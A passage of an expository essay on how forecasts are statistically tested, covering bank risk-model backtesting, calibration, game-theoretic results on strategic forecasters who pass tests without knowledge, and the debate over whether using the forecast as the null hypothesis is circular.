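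Elsewhere in the same document, the Committee concedes that no single cut-off gives both a low chance of rejecting a right model and a low chance of accepting every relevant wrong one, so it chose three zones. If supervisors passed only banks with two exceptions or fewer, a model with a true exception rate of 2% would pass 12.2% of the time, but supervisors would also reject 45.7% of right models.

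The only way to reduce both errors is to collect more data. To hold each of them to 5% when the choice is between a true rate of 1% and one of 2%, a supervisor would need about 1,600 trading days, or more than six years. Few banks keep the same model and the same kind of portfolio for that long. (Forecasters of US presidential elections have an even worse shortage, with one election every four years.)

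The current rule, in the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, keeps the 250 days and the three zones but renames the yellow zone amber. The multiplier on a bank's modelled capital requirement is 1.50 in the green zone, rises from 1.70 to 1.92 across the amber zone and reaches 2.00 in the red. Individual trading desks now face a backtest too. A desk loses the right to use its model if in a year it has more than 12 exceptions to the figure that losses should exceed on 1% of days, or more than 30 to the figure they should exceed on 2.5% of days. The limit of 12 is generous, since by the Committee's own probabilities a desk with a true exception rate of 3% would stay within it 96% of the time, and one with a true rate of 5% would do so 52% of the time.

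Canada and Japan already apply this version, the EU will from January 2027, and the UK is expected to extend it to internal models in 2028, according to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) .../... amending Regulation (EU) No 575/2013* (2026). The United States published a new proposal in March 2026 without a start date. *Banks' Backtesting Exceptions during the COVID-19 Crash* (Abboud, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) describes an American rule that has the same cut-offs and uses multipliers from 3.00 to 4.00.

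### Too many ways to be wrong

A supervisor who waited long enough could make the test powerful against a true rate of 2%, but passing it still would not show that a model was right. Nolde and Ziegel (2017), in *Elicitability and Backtesting*, use "traditional backtest" for any test whose null hypothesis is that the risk measurement procedure is correct. They find the word "passed" somewhat misleading for such tests. To conclude that the null hypothesis is true, with a small and known chance of error, the tester would have to control the power, and this "can virtually never be done, as the alternative is too broad".

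The table above covers only four wrong models, each with the same exception rate every day. A model with a true rate of 1.1% is also wrong, and it stays green 86% of the time. One with a true rate of 0.5% overstates the risk, and it stays green 99% of the time, more often than a model that is exactly right. This second error is realistic. Abboud and colleagues cite research that found banks' figures too cautious both before and after the 2008 financial crisis. A cautious bank's green result is no evidence that its forecasts are accurate, though supervisors may not mind the caution.

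Naming the smallest error worth detecting, as a tester can do for 20 forecasts of 70%, only partly solves the problem. It lets a supervisor ignore a true rate of 1.1%. But the rate could also differ between Mondays and Fridays, between calm and volatile markets, or between trading desks, and the supervisor would need to work out the test's power to detect each of these differences.

In Nolde and Ziegel's own data, some wrong forecasts very probably passed. They tested several ways of forecasting the daily risk of the NASDAQ Composite, an American share index, and could not reject the more flexible ones. But they also note that, for a given body of information, only one forecast is right in the sense they were testing. If two models use the same information and give different forecasts, at least one of them is wrong, even if the test rejects neither.

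They still see a use for traditional backtests, because a rejection exposes a bad model, and statisticians have long used goodness-of-fit tests in the same way. To choose between models, they recommend comparative backtests, which score one model against another.

### Are share prices right?

The price of a share can be treated as a forecast of the cash the company will eventually pay its owners, discounted to today's value. Economists who call the stock market efficient mean, roughly, that this forecast is right given what investors know. If it is, nobody should be able to predict from past returns whether a share will do unusually well or badly next month. Economists looked for such patterns and counted a failure to find them as evidence for efficiency.

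Summers (1986), in *Does the Stock Market Rationally Reflect Fundamental Values?*, found that the usual tests had very low power to detect an inefficient market. An earlier version, *Do We Really Know That Financial Markets Are Efficient?*, states more fully that prices can differ substantially from fundamental value for a long time without leaving a statistically discernible trace in returns.

This may seem surprising, since a large error ought to be easy to see. A simple model shows why it might not be. Suppose that a share's price typically strays 20% from its true value, and that on average 2% of the gap closes each month, so that half of it remains after about three years. Suppose also that news about the company's true value moves the price by 4% in a typical month. Write G for the typical gap, c for the fraction that closes each month and N for the typical effect of news. The correlation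 between one month's return and the next is then

−c²G² / (2cG² + N²) = −0.000016 / 0.0032 = −0.005.

In an efficient market the correlation would be zero. With 50 years of monthly returns, chance alone moves the measured correlation by about 0.041 in either direction, eight times the effect the economist is looking for. A test at the 5% level would reject efficiency 5.2% of the time in this badly mispriced market, compared with 5% in an efficient one. A pass is therefore about 1.002 times as likely in an efficient market as in this one. The economist would need nearly 13,000 years of data for an even chance of detecting the mispricing.

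Tests that use returns over several years at a time do better, because more of the gap has time to close. But 50 years contain only ten separate five-year periods, so these tests are also short of data.

Summers thought it unlikely that traders would make up for the tests' weakness by buying or selling mispriced shares until the prices were right, because would-be speculators face the same problem as economists. In the example, a share that is 20% too expensive loses only about 0.4% a month as the gap closes, while its price moves by nearly 6% in a typical month for all reasons. A trader who bet against it could easily lose money for years, and would find it hard to tell a sound strategy from a bad one.

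Because the tests had low power, the failed searches for patterns added little support for market efficiency. Low power doesn't show that the market is inefficient either, so economists who had believed in efficiency for other reasons could go on doing so.

### Rain every other day

In the share-price example, the record contains some evidence of the error, but far too little for the test to detect it. Sometimes a test fails to detect an error even when the evidence is overwhelming.

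Suppose it rains every other day without fail in a town where a forecaster says 50% every morning. After 20 days it has rained on 10, and after 2,000 days it has rained on 1,000. A test that compares the stated probability with the frequency of rain gives a p-value of 100% each time. The forecaster will pass however long the record gets, so the test has zero power in this case.

But anyone who remembers yesterday's weather can forecast much better, because it rains after every dry day and never after a wet one. Sorting the days by whether the day before was wet or dry makes the error obvious. If each day had an independent 50% chance of rain, the chance of 20 days alternating perfectly would be about 1 in 524,000.

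Still, 50% is the right probability for someone who ignores yesterday's weather, though not for someone who knows it. Dawid (2018) argues in *On Individual Risk* that the probabilities of single events in general are relative to a specified body of information. The null hypothesis "the forecast is right" is incomplete until the tester specifies that information.

Nolde and Ziegel make the distinction precise for risk forecasts. Let I = 1 on a day with an exception and I = 0 on any other day. A model that states a 1% loss figure is calibrated on average if, for each day,

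P(I = 1) = 1%,

and conditionally calibrated if, for each day,

P(I = 1 | everything known the day before) = 1%.

The first probability applies to an observer who knows nothing about recent events. The second has to hold in every situation the bank could have recognised in advance, including the day after a market crash. A conditionally calibrated model is always calibrated on average, but the reverse is not always true, as the rain forecaster shows. Here "everything known" means all the information the tester has chosen to include, such as past losses.

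A forecaster who correctly said 0% and 100% on alternate days would do no better on a test of average calibration than one who said 50% every day. Nolde and Ziegel list this insensitivity to additional information among the weaknesses of traditional backtests.

### Exceptions that come in clusters

Financial markets have long calm periods and short turbulent ones, so a bank can have the right number of exceptions overall but too many of them in the turbulent periods. Suppose a bank states the same loss figure every day. Losses exceed it on 0.2% of days in nine calm years out of ten, and on 8.2% of days in the turbulent tenth year. The average is 0.9 × 0.2% + 0.1 × 8.2% = 1%, which is the intended rate.

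This model is wrong every day, because the true exception rate is never 1%. It is most wrong in the turbulent year, when the bank can expect about 20 exceptions and most needs its capital. Yet it will be in the green zone in 90% of years, slightly more often than a correct model. A supervisor who looked at any one of the calm years would have no reason for concern.

Christoffersen (1998), in *Evaluating interval forecasts*, objected that most of the literature tested only whether the overall rate was correct, and implicitly assumed that the typical size of forecast errors never changes. He proposed a framework for testing conditional calibration. Part of it tests whether exceptions cluster by treating the record as a Markov chain, a sequence in which the probability of each result may depend on the one before. The tester compares how often an exception follows another exception with how often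 one follows an ordinary day. Both rates should be 1% if the model is conditionally calibrated.

Suppose a bank has four exceptions in 250 days, all on consecutive days. Four exceptions put it in the green zone. But three of the four days after an exception (75%) were also exceptions, compared with one of the 245 days after an ordinary day (0.4%). If exceptions fell at random, four of them would land on consecutive days in about one in 640,000 such records. The supervisor could have found the problem in the same 250 days of data by checking the order of the exceptions as well as their number.

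Something like this happened when the coronavirus pandemic hit the markets in March 2020. Abboud and colleagues report that nine systemically important banks had 57 exceptions in the first quarter, an average of 6.3 each. A correct model would produce about 0.6 in a quarter, and if the days were independent, it would produce six or more only about once in 26,000 quarters. The exceptions would have raised the banks' capital requirements by $3.3 billion, but US regulators decided not to count any that occurred between 6 and 27 March.

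The authors, several of them Federal Reserve staff, attribute the exceptions mainly to extraordinary markets rather than bad models. As evidence, they tried some standard models on a simple mixture of shares, government bonds and corporate bonds. The best model, which adjusts its estimate of risk daily in response to recent market movements, would have had six exceptions in the quarter, while models based on the past year's returns would have had nine. The banks therefore did about as well as the best of these models, even though their portfolios were more complicated.

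This is a good argument against penalising the banks, but it doesn't make their forecasts right. All these models understated the risk in the same few weeks, so the comparison suggests only that no better model was readily available. The Basel Committee foresaw in 1996 that a sudden change in the markets could produce many exceptions with the same cause, and it allowed supervisors to treat them more leniently, though only in the most extraordinary circumstances. Such leniency makes the official record less informative. A bank that ended 2020 in the green zone because of the exclusion had passed a test that left out the three weeks in which its model was most likely to fail.

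Counting exceptions also ignores their size. A loss one dollar above the stated figure and a loss ten times as large each count once, although the Basel Committee tells supervisors to worry more about the larger loss. The choice of which profits and losses to count can also hide errors. Suppose a bank states a figure of $10 million, its portfolio loses $10.5 million, and it earns $1 million in fees on the same day. If the fees count, there is no exception. The current rules therefore exclude fees. They also require banks to count exceptions twice, once with the day's actual trading and once as if the portfolio had not changed since the previous evening, and they use the higher count.

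Christoffersen's test for clusters can also miss patterns. Clements and Taylor (2003), in *Evaluating interval forecasts of high-frequency financial data*, studied returns within the trading day on futures contracts for the FTSE 100, a British share index. They showed that the test's Markov chain approach is unsuitable when volatility rises and falls on a regular schedule, and they considered a modified version and a test based on regression instead. Suppose a bank's only four exceptions fall on the last trading day of each quarter. The total is acceptable and no two are on consecutive days, so both the count and the check for clusters miss a pattern that was predictable from the calendar. A forecaster who knows which patterns the tester will check could also place the errors elsewhere on purpose.

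## Can a forecaster who knows nothing pass?

A bank could stay in the green zone without knowing anything about its losses. If it forecasts a loss of a trillion dollars on 248 of the 250 trading days and a profit of a trillion dollars on the other two, it will have exactly two exceptions. No supervisor would accept such figures, but game theorists have found subtler strategies that work against a wide range of tests. Olszewski (2015), in *Calibration and Expert Testing*, calls this field "strategic hypothesis testing". The forecaster it typically studies knows how the test works but knows nothing about the events.

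Some tests are easy to beat. Suppose a tester adds up a forecaster's stated probabilities of rain and compares the sum with the number of wet days. A forecaster who starts with 0%, then says 100% after every wet day and 0% after every dry one, can't fail. Each forecast after the first repeats the previous day's weather, so the two totals never differ by more than one. If wet and dry days alternate, this forecaster still passes despite being wrong every day after the first.

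A calibration test detects this trick because it groups the days by stated probability and checks each group separately. A forecaster who knows nothing needs a random device, such as a coin, to pass it.

### Calibration without knowledge

*Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) treats forecasting as a game against Nature, an opponent who chooses the weather to make the forecaster do badly. If the forecaster doesn't randomise, Nature can work out each forecast in advance and choose rain whenever the forecast is below 50% and a dry day otherwise. Every probability the forecaster uses will then miss the observed frequency of rain by at least 50 percentage points. But if the forecaster randomises, and Nature has to choose the weather before seeing the forecast, the forecaster can bring the stated probabilities as close as desired to the observed frequencies in the long run, whatever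 weather Nature chooses.

Foster (1999), in *A Proof of Calibration Via Blackwell's Approachability Theorem*, gives a short recipe. The forecaster divides the scale from 0% to 100% into equal ranges, say ten, and only ever states the middle of a range: 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%. The 45% forecast is "on target" if it rained on 40% to 50% of the days when the forecaster used it. A forecast that the forecaster has never used also counts as on target. Each day the forecaster follows two rules:

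1. If any forecast is on target, state it.
2. If none is, find two neighbouring forecasts where it rained too often after the lower one and too rarely after the upper one, and choose between them at random.

Such a pair always exists when the second rule applies. It can't have rained too rarely for the 5% forecast, whose range starts at 0%, or too often for the 95% forecast, whose range ends at 100%. So if every forecast is off target, it rained too often at the bottom of the scale and too rarely at the top, and the error changes direction somewhere in between.

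Suppose that no forecast is on target, and that it rained on 22 of the 40 days with a 45% forecast and on 24 of the 60 days with a 55% forecast. The two ranges meet at 50%, which would mean 20 and 30 wet days, so the 45% forecast has 2 wet days too many and the 55% forecast has 6 too few. The forecaster then says 45% with probability 6/(6 + 2), or 75%, and 55% with probability 25%. The new day will change the error of the chosen forecast by half a day. The sum of the squared errors is now 2² + 6² = 40, and the table gives its value tomorrow.

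| Weather | Forecaster says 45% (75% chance) | Forecaster says 55% (25% chance) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 42.25 | 34.25 | 40.25 |
| Dry | 38.25 | 46.25 | 40.25 |

The average is the same in both rows, so Nature gains nothing by choosing one kind of weather over the other. In general, the sum of squares over all ten forecasts rises by at most 1 a day on average. After 10,000 days the sum is at most about 10,000, so any one forecast is typically off target by no more than 100 days, or 1% of the record. Cutting that percentage to a tenth requires a record 100 times as long. Gupta and Ramdas (2022), in *Faster online calibration without randomization*, prove that this rate is in general the best possible for randomised forecasts.

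The forecaster doesn't need to know any meteorology to do this. If it rains every day, someone who tries the forecasts in order from 5% upwards will reach 95% on the tenth day and stay there. The randomising doesn't have to look strange either. Foster points out that it only hides the last digit of the forecast, because the two candidate forecasts are adjacent.

A tester might add checks, for instance by looking at odd and even days separately, but a few extra checks can still miss a simple pattern. *Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 2011) gives an example in which two dry days always follow two wet ones and vice versa. A forecaster who says 50% every day is calibrated on both odd and even days, but a check on the days after two dry ones, when it always rains, exposes the error. Foster and Vohra also report a result by Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Vohra that, for any list of such checks, even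 one containing every check a computer could carry out, some randomised strategy passes them all in the long run.

Such a forecaster's past record will always fit the forecasts. This does not guarantee that future outcomes will fit them too, which is usually what people want to know when they ask for a forecaster's record.

### Sandroni's theorem

Calibration tests are one case of a general result. Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, considered tests that give a verdict after a fixed number of days, using only the forecasts and the outcomes. Each test must also have at least a 1 − ε chance of passing a forecaster who states the true probabilities, whatever they are, where ε is the significance level, such as 5%. For every such test, there is a randomised strategy that requires no knowledge of the weather and has at least a 1 − ε chance of passing on every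 possible sequence of outcomes.

The result is easy to see in a one-day test. Suppose a forecaster says the chance of rain is 50%, and the tester rejects the forecast if it rains. If the true chance is 50%, the tester will reject a correct forecaster half the time, far more often than the 5% allowed. The same is true if the tester rejects the forecast when it stays dry. The tester therefore has to pass anyone who says 50%.

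For longer tests, always saying 50% may fail, and the proof uses a game:

1. Nature chooses a sequence of wet and dry days, and the forecaster chooses a method of forecasting. The forecaster scores 1 for passing the test and 0 for failing it. Nature wants the score to be as low as possible, so this is a zero-sum game.
2. Suppose Nature has to announce its strategy first. It may pick the sequence at random, but it must reveal the odds.
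3. The forecaster uses those odds to work out the chance of rain each day, given the weather so far, and states it.
4. The forecasts are now the true probabilities. The test has to pass them with a chance of at least 1 − ε, so the forecaster scores at least that much on average, whatever strategy Nature announced.
5. By the minimax theorem, the forecaster can guarantee the same average score without hearing Nature's strategy. Some single randomised strategy therefore passes with a chance of at least 1 − ε against every sequence.

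Rock-paper-scissors may make the fifth step more believable. A player who knows the odds with which an opponent chooses rock, paper or scissors can always at least break even on average. The minimax theorem implies that a player who doesn't know the odds can do so too, using a random strategy that works against every opponent. Choosing each option with probability one third is such a strategy.

Sandroni's proof shows that a winning strategy exists but doesn't give a practical way to find it. With 20 days and 11 permitted forecasts (0%, 10% and so on up to 100%), there are 11 to the power of 1,048,575 non-random forecasting methods, a number with more than a million digits. The winning strategy may involve choosing at random among many of them. If the test is calibration, the forecaster can use Foster's recipe instead of searching for a strategy.

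### What a pass is worth when the forecaster knows the test

Suppose a test passes informed forecasters at least 95% of the time, and an uninformed forecaster uses a strategy that Sandroni's theorem proves to exist. The uninformed forecaster also passes at least 95% of the time, so a pass is at most 1/0.95, or about 1.05, times as likely from an informed forecaster as from an uninformed one. A longer record doesn't raise this limit, because the theorem applies to tests of any finite length.

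Olszewski and Sandroni (2009), in *A nonmanipulable test*, describe what this means for a client hiring an expert. Suppose the client offers $1,000 for a forecast and imposes a $10,000 penalty if a test with a 5% error rate rejects it. An informed expert can expect to gain at least $1,000 − 0.05 × $10,000 = $500. The client hopes the penalty will deter uninformed experts, since someone who failed 95% of the time would lose $8,500 on average. But an uninformed expert who knows how to beat the test can also expect to gain at least $500, and so accepts the contract too.

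Keeping the test secret doesn't necessarily help the client. The client might pick one of several tests at random, with odds the expert knows. In their survey, Foster and Vohra treat this arrangement as one larger test, so the theorem applies to it too.

This does not imply that wrong forecasts usually pass. Someone who sincerely says 70% about every toss of a fair coin will fail a long enough test. The theorem applies only to a forecaster who knows the test, or at least the odds of facing each possible test, and chooses forecasts to pass it. It is therefore a poor reason to distrust a meteorologist who uses a physical model and would issue the same forecasts without a test, but a much better reason for caution when an expert's pay depends on a published calibration score.

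Olszewski and Sandroni note that strategic forecasts can also stay far from the true probabilities forever. These forecasts have the properties that one particular test checks, but need not have any others.

Experts who know the probabilities may also have reasons to misstate them. *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (2024) studies an expert who wants to influence a decision-maker and must pass a calibration test to be believed. Calibration limits how often the expert can use each forecast in the long run, but it still leaves the expert some choice. For example, an expert who knows which half of a set of projects will fail can give every project a 50% chance of success and remain calibrated, without helping the decision-maker tell the projects apart.

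### Asking for the whole theory in advance

Each way around the theorem drops an assumption that its proof needs. One way is to make the forecaster reveal more. In the tests so far, the forecaster states one day's probability at a time, and the tester never learns what the forecast would have been if the weather had been different. Dekel and Feinberg (2005), in *Non-Bayesian Testing of a Stochastic Prediction*, instead require the forecaster to give, before the first day, a complete theory that states the chance of rain after every possible history. They show that some test of such theories is safe from manipulation. Their proof assumes the continuum hypothesis, a statement about the sizes of infinite sets that the usual axioms of mathematics can neither prove nor refute. Olszewski and Sandroni construct an explicit test without this assumption.

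In Olszewski and Sandroni's test, an expert who states the true theory passes with probability 1. However an uninformed expert randomizes over theories, there is a "large" set of weather sequences on which he is certain to fail. "Large" is a technical term here, and a large set can have probability zero. For example, the sequences in which the frequency of rain never settles down form a large set, but a fair coin has probability zero of producing one. So Olszewski and Sandroni don't claim that an uninformed expert is likely to fail. Their test deters an uninformed expert who judges a contract by its worst case, but a more optimistic one might still sign.

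The original version produces a result only after infinitely many days. A modified version can reject a theory after finitely many days, but Foster and Vohra warn that the wait can be extremely long and depends on the forecaster.

*Many inspections are manipulable* (Shmaya, 2008) proves that an uninformed expert who states only one day's probability at a time can pass practically any test that does not reject the truth, even one that uses an infinite record. The exceptions are tests so irregular that constructing one requires the axiom of choice, which lets mathematicians make infinitely many selections without a rule for making them. In practice, the tester gains more from learning what the expert would have forecast in other circumstances than from collecting more data.

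### Bringing in a second expert

Suppose a coin toss each night sets the next day's chance of rain at 90% after heads and 10% after tails. A forecaster who can't see the coin should say 50% every day, and those forecasts are correct given what the forecaster knows. A test that is very likely to pass any correct model is very likely to pass these forecasts too, so it can't expose the forecaster's ignorance of the coin.

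Suppose a second expert sees the coin and forecasts 90% or 10% accordingly. If the likelier weather occurs on 18 of the next 20 days, the record is (0.9/0.5)^18 × (0.1/0.5)^2, or about 1,570, times as probable under the second expert's forecasts as under the first's. In *Comparative Testing of Experts*, Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008) trace the single-expert paradox to the equivalence between a lottery over probabilities and a single set of average probabilities, which an uninformed forecaster can state. The equivalence no longer holds when another expert knows the result of the lottery.

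Their test compares the probabilities that the two experts assigned to the actual outcomes. It identifies the informed expert within a fixed time, to any desired degree of precision. An uninformed expert can avoid losing only by giving nearly the same forecasts as the informed one on all but a limited number of days.

*Testing Multiple Forecasters* (Feinberg and Stewart, 2008) extends the calibration test instead. The extended test groups periods by the combination of forecasts the experts gave. For example, one group might contain all the months in which one expert put the chance of rising unemployment at 40% and another put it at 30%. The frequency of rises in those months can't match both forecasts, so if the disagreement keeps recurring, at least one expert will fail. An expert who knows the true probabilities is certain to pass in the long run, whatever the others do. An uninformed expert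 tested alongside one who knows them will fail, except when the true probabilities belong to a set that is "small" in the same technical sense as before.

Comparing experts works less well when none of them is informed. A stricter version of Feinberg and Stewart's test stops two uninformed experts from both passing, again with "small" exceptions, but it also fails some true experts. This version does not work if the uninformed experts coordinate their random choices, because they can then act as one person. An expert who knows exactly how a rival will forecast again faces a single-expert test, with the rival's forecasts as part of the test.

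### Narrowing the possible truths

In the third step of Sandroni's proof, the forecaster states the average of all the weather patterns that Nature might choose. A tester can block this step by restricting the acceptable theories so that an average of them isn't always acceptable.

The ordinary 20-event test does this if the forecaster has to state one fixed chance for all 20 events beforehand. Suppose an uninformed forecaster says 50%, and the tester rejects the forecast if the number of events that happen is 5 or more away from 10. If the true chance is 90%, the forecaster passes only about 1% of the time. An even mixture of a 90% chance and a 10% chance would allow for both possibilities, but it differs from a fixed 50% chance because early events would then carry information about later ones. The forecaster can't express that by stating one fixed chance.

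*Testing Theories with Learnable and Predictive Representations* (Al-Najjar, Sandroni and colleagues, 2010) uses a much broader class of theories, which includes the standard processes in statistics. The expert has to name a date by which there will be enough data to predict future frequencies sharply. An expert who knows the process passes, and an uninformed one can't manipulate the test. *Merging and testing opinions* (2014) and *A prequential test for exchangeable theories* (2013) obtain similar results with other restrictions. Stewart, Feinberg's co-author, takes a Bayesian approach, in which the tester starts with beliefs about which processes are likely and true experts may fail with a small probability according to those beliefs.

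All these methods can reject a correct forecaster if the truth is of a kind that the tester excluded or thought very unlikely. How much that matters depends on the subject. A tester who assumes that a die has the same chances on every throw risks little, but one who assumes that the chances in financial markets never change could reject the only expert who saw a crisis coming.

### Limits on computing

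Sandroni's forecaster may need an enormous amount of computation. Fortnow and Vohra (2006), in *The Complexity of Forecast Testing*, designed a quick test that exploits this. The tester reads the sequence of outcomes as a code for a large number followed by some other numbers. If those other numbers are the large number's prime factors, the tester checks the probability the forecaster gave them once the large number was known. The forecaster fails if that probability was below ε, say 5%, and passes in every other case.

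Someone who states the true probabilities will rarely fail the test, because correct factors with a true chance below 5% will appear less than 5% of the time. But an uninformed forecaster who wants to be sure of passing has to give the correct factors a chance of at least 5% for every large number, in case they appear. Anyone could then use the forecasts to factor numbers. Sixty random continuations drawn from the forecasts would include the right factors with a probability of about 95%, and multiplication would show which continuation was right. No known method factors all large numbers quickly on an ordinary computer, and many encryption systems depend on that difficulty.

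The result shows that manipulation can be too hard to carry out, but the test is artificial, since weather records don't contain lists of prime factors. Familiar tests are easier to manipulate. *Expressible inspections* (2013) reports that researchers have found a reasonably fast manipulating algorithm for each calibration test, meaning one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the record.

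*Testing Experts Who Can Learn* (2023) replaces the test with a contract whose payments depend on the outcomes, and studies whether informed experts would accept it and uninformed ones refuse. If expertise consists only of knowing from the start which model is correct, separating the two groups is again impossible. The paper therefore also considers experts who learn as observations accumulate, and whose knowledge shows in how precisely they can eventually predict.

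## Does taking the forecast's correctness as the null assume the conclusion?

When a forecast passes a test whose null hypothesis is that it is correct, many people conclude that it is right. Critics object that this reasoning is circular, because the tester assumed the forecast was correct at the start. If they are right, this choice of null hypothesis favours even forecasters who have never tried to game the test.

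The geographer Li An raised the objection on a mailing list of ecologists in 2010. People who test ecological models usually take "the model and the data do not differ" as the null hypothesis and keep it unless they find substantial evidence against it. Li An thought this was reasonable for a drug trial but not for a model, and argued that the null hypothesis for a model should be that it differs from the data, so that the modeller needs strong evidence that they agree.

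Robinson and Froese (2004), in *Model validation using equivalence tests*, pointed out that a low-power test is, perversely, more likely to validate a model, such as one of forest growth. The table shows the size of this effect for a forecaster who gives every event a 70% chance. Each row uses the same kind of rule as the 20-event test, made as strict as possible while rejecting a correct forecaster at most 5% of the time.

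| Events in the record | Forecaster passes if the true chance is 70% | Forecaster passes if the true chance is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 98.9% | 82.8% |
| 20 | 97.5% | 58.8% |
| 50 | 95.7% | 16.1% |

A forecaster who says 70% about fair coins, and wants to pass, should therefore keep the record as short as possible.

In *Equivalence Testing and Practical Significance Testing for Economics*, the economist Jack Fitzgerald (2025) makes the same two complaints about research that claims to find no effect. He says that such researchers "start by assuming they're right" and that imprecise data help them, which makes their reasoning an appeal to ignorance. He re-examined 876 estimates behind claims of "no effect" in five leading economics journals. Depending on the method, between 36% and 63% of them could not rule out effects that he considers far from negligible, more often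 because the data were imprecise than because the estimates were large.

Fitzgerald also studied a check that resembles a forecast test more closely, because researchers use it to defend their own assumptions. Suppose that everyone who scores at least 60 in an exam gets a scholarship. Economists can estimate the scholarship's effect by comparing students who scored 59 with students who scored 60, provided that nobody could manipulate their own score to reach the cut-off. They check this by testing for a jump in the number of students at the cut-off. The null hypothesis is that there is no jump, and the economists hope not to reject it. In a sample of 36 published papers, 44% of these checks could not rule out a jump of 50%.

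### Supposing and concluding

The charge of circularity treats two separate steps as one. In the first, the tester supposes that the forecast is right and works out what should happen if it is. This is ordinary conditional reasoning, and it doesn't commit the tester to believing the forecast. In the same way, a mathematician can prove that there is no largest prime by first supposing that there is one.

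In the second step, the tester finds no contradiction and concludes that the forecast is right. Meehl, like Fisher, stressed that a failed prediction can refute a theory but a successful one can't prove it, since other theories may predict the same thing. He complained that psychologists often counted successes and failures as if they were equally informative.

The second step is a more serious error when the forecast could not easily have failed the test. Take a 70% forecast of a single event. If the event happens, the p-value is 100%. If it doesn't, the p-value is 30%, because the forecast gave that outcome a 30% chance. Neither is close to the 5% level. A single event can reject a forecast at that level only if the forecast was at least 95% or at most 5%.

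A second event doesn't help. If the forecast is right, neither event happens 9% of the time, exactly one happens 42% of the time, and both happen 49% of the time. The p-values for these outcomes are 9%, 100% and 58%, so the forecast passes whatever happens. The evaluator could have written "consistent with the observations" before knowing either outcome. Anyone who was 50% sure of the forecast should still be 50% sure after hearing that it passed. The charge of circularity is right in this case, because the test adds no evidence to the assumption that the forecast is correct.

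Rejection becomes possible with three events, if none of them happens, since that outcome has a probability of 2.7% under the forecast. An overly cautious forecaster who says 70% about events that are certain to happen can't fail until there have been eleven of them.

The outcomes can still be weak evidence when the test result is worthless. If both events happen, the likelihood ratio is 0.49/0.25, which favours a 70% chance over a 50% chance by about 2 to 1. If neither happens, the ratio is 0.09/0.25, which favours the 50% chance by nearly 3 to 1.

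To make the test harder, An suggested keeping the null hypothesis only if the p-value is above, say, 0.9. This doesn't solve the problem. When exactly one of the two events happens, the p-value is 1, so the forecast meets even An's standard. Yet that result is slightly more probable if the events are fair coin flips (50%) than if the forecast is correct (42%). A high p-value shows that the data are close to what the forecast predicts on average, but in a short record they may be just as close to what many other forecasts predict.

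### The frog in the pond

A reply to An quoted an example from Michael McCarthy's *Bayesian Methods for Ecology* (2007). An ecologist spends 20 minutes at a pond in Melbourne, searching the edge and listening for the southern brown tree frog, and doesn't find it. When the frog is present, ecologists detect it on 80% of visits.

Suppose she takes "the frog is absent" as the null hypothesis. An absent frog is certain to go undetected, so the p-value is 1.0 and the hypothesis passes. If she instead starts from "the frog is present", she would miss it 20% of the time, so the p-value is 0.2 and this hypothesis passes too. If she takes a hypothesis to be true because it passes, she will report that the pond has no frogs in the first case and that it has frogs in the second. As McCarthy says, the answer depends on which null hypothesis she chose. He says this surprises people because they neglect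 statistical power.

Only the pass for "absent" is any evidence, however. One visit can't reject "present" at the 5% level, whether or not she finds a frog, so that hypothesis was guaranteed to pass. "Absent" could have failed, because if the frog was there, she had an 80% chance of finding it and refuting the hypothesis. An empty visit is therefore five times as probable if the frog is absent as if it is present.

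McCarthy uses this ratio to update the probability that the pond has the frog. If half the ponds in the area have the frog, the probability that this one does falls from 50% to 17% (1 in 6). For a large, leafy pond that started at 75%, it falls to 37.5%. Both calculations use the same evidence, and neither requires the ecologist to presume that one hypothesis is true until the evidence rejects it.

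A second empty visit would settle the disagreement. If the frog is present and the visits are independent, the ecologist would miss it twice in a row only 4% of the time, so she could then reject "present". The p-value for "absent" would still be 1.0, and McCarthy notes that further empty visits would not change it. The choice of null hypothesis decided the answer only while there were too few data to reject either one.

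### Meehl's paradox

Scientists in some fields treat their own theory as the null hypothesis, while those in other fields treat it as the alternative. Better data therefore make the theory more likely to be rejected in the first case and more likely to be supported in the second. The psychologist Meehl called this a paradox in 1967.

Physical theories usually predict a number. Physicists take this number as the null hypothesis and test whether the measured value differs from it by more than the measurement error. As measurements improve, fewer results are consistent with the theory, so agreement is stronger evidence for it.

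Most psychological theories predict only a direction, for example that one group of children will score higher than another. The psychologist takes "there is no difference, or one in the other direction" as the null hypothesis and hopes to reject it. More data make this easier. Meehl argued that groups almost never have exactly the same average, which makes rejecting the null less of an achievement. He and his colleague David Lykken had data on more than 55,000 high school seniors in Minnesota, covering 45 miscellaneous variables such as birth order, religious preference and interest in woodworking. They found a statistically significant relationship in 91% of the pairs of variables.

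With enough data, then, a psychologist will find some difference between almost any two groups. A theory with no merit that predicts only the direction of the difference will be right half the time. Meehl compared this to a meteorological theory that "successfully predicted" rain on 17 April in a place where it rains on half the days in April.

The table gives a numerical example of the paradox. It assumes that in both fields the true value differs from the null value by a tenth of a standard deviation and tests use the 5% level. The physical theory predicts the null value, so it is slightly wrong. The psychological theory predicts a direction chosen by a coin toss.

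| Measurements | Wrong physical theory survives | Worthless psychological theory succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 92% | 7% |
| 100 | 83% | 13% |
| 400 | 48% | 32% |
| 2,500 | 0.1% | 50% |

Meehl (1990) restated the argument as a contrast between strong theories, which a significant result can falsify, and weak ones, which it supports. People still overlook it. In the blog post *OK, I reread that classic paper by Paul Meehl, and* (2026), the writer admits missing the point entirely, although Meehl put it in italics in his first paragraph.

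A forecaster whose forecast is taken as the null hypothesis is in the physicist's position, so Meehl's paradox partly supports using this null. With 2,500 measurements, a bad theory is much less likely to pass this test than the other one, but with only 25, a slightly wrong theory nearly always passes, which is the situation that Robinson and Froese complain about. The critics' objection therefore applies to short or noisy records and weakens as the data improve.

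Meehl's argument also raises a problem that more data can't fix. If a difference of exactly zero almost never occurs, a true chance of exactly 70% presumably doesn't either. Every pass is then a type II error, and "the forecast is right" is false as well as unproved. Serlin and Lapsley answered Meehl in *Rationality in Psychological Research* (1985) with a "good-enough principle", which has researchers specify in advance how close to the prediction a result must be. Many modellers never claimed more than that their models were close enough. *Testing ecological models* (Rykiel, 1996) denies that validating a model certifies the truth of the science behind it.

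### Replies to the charge

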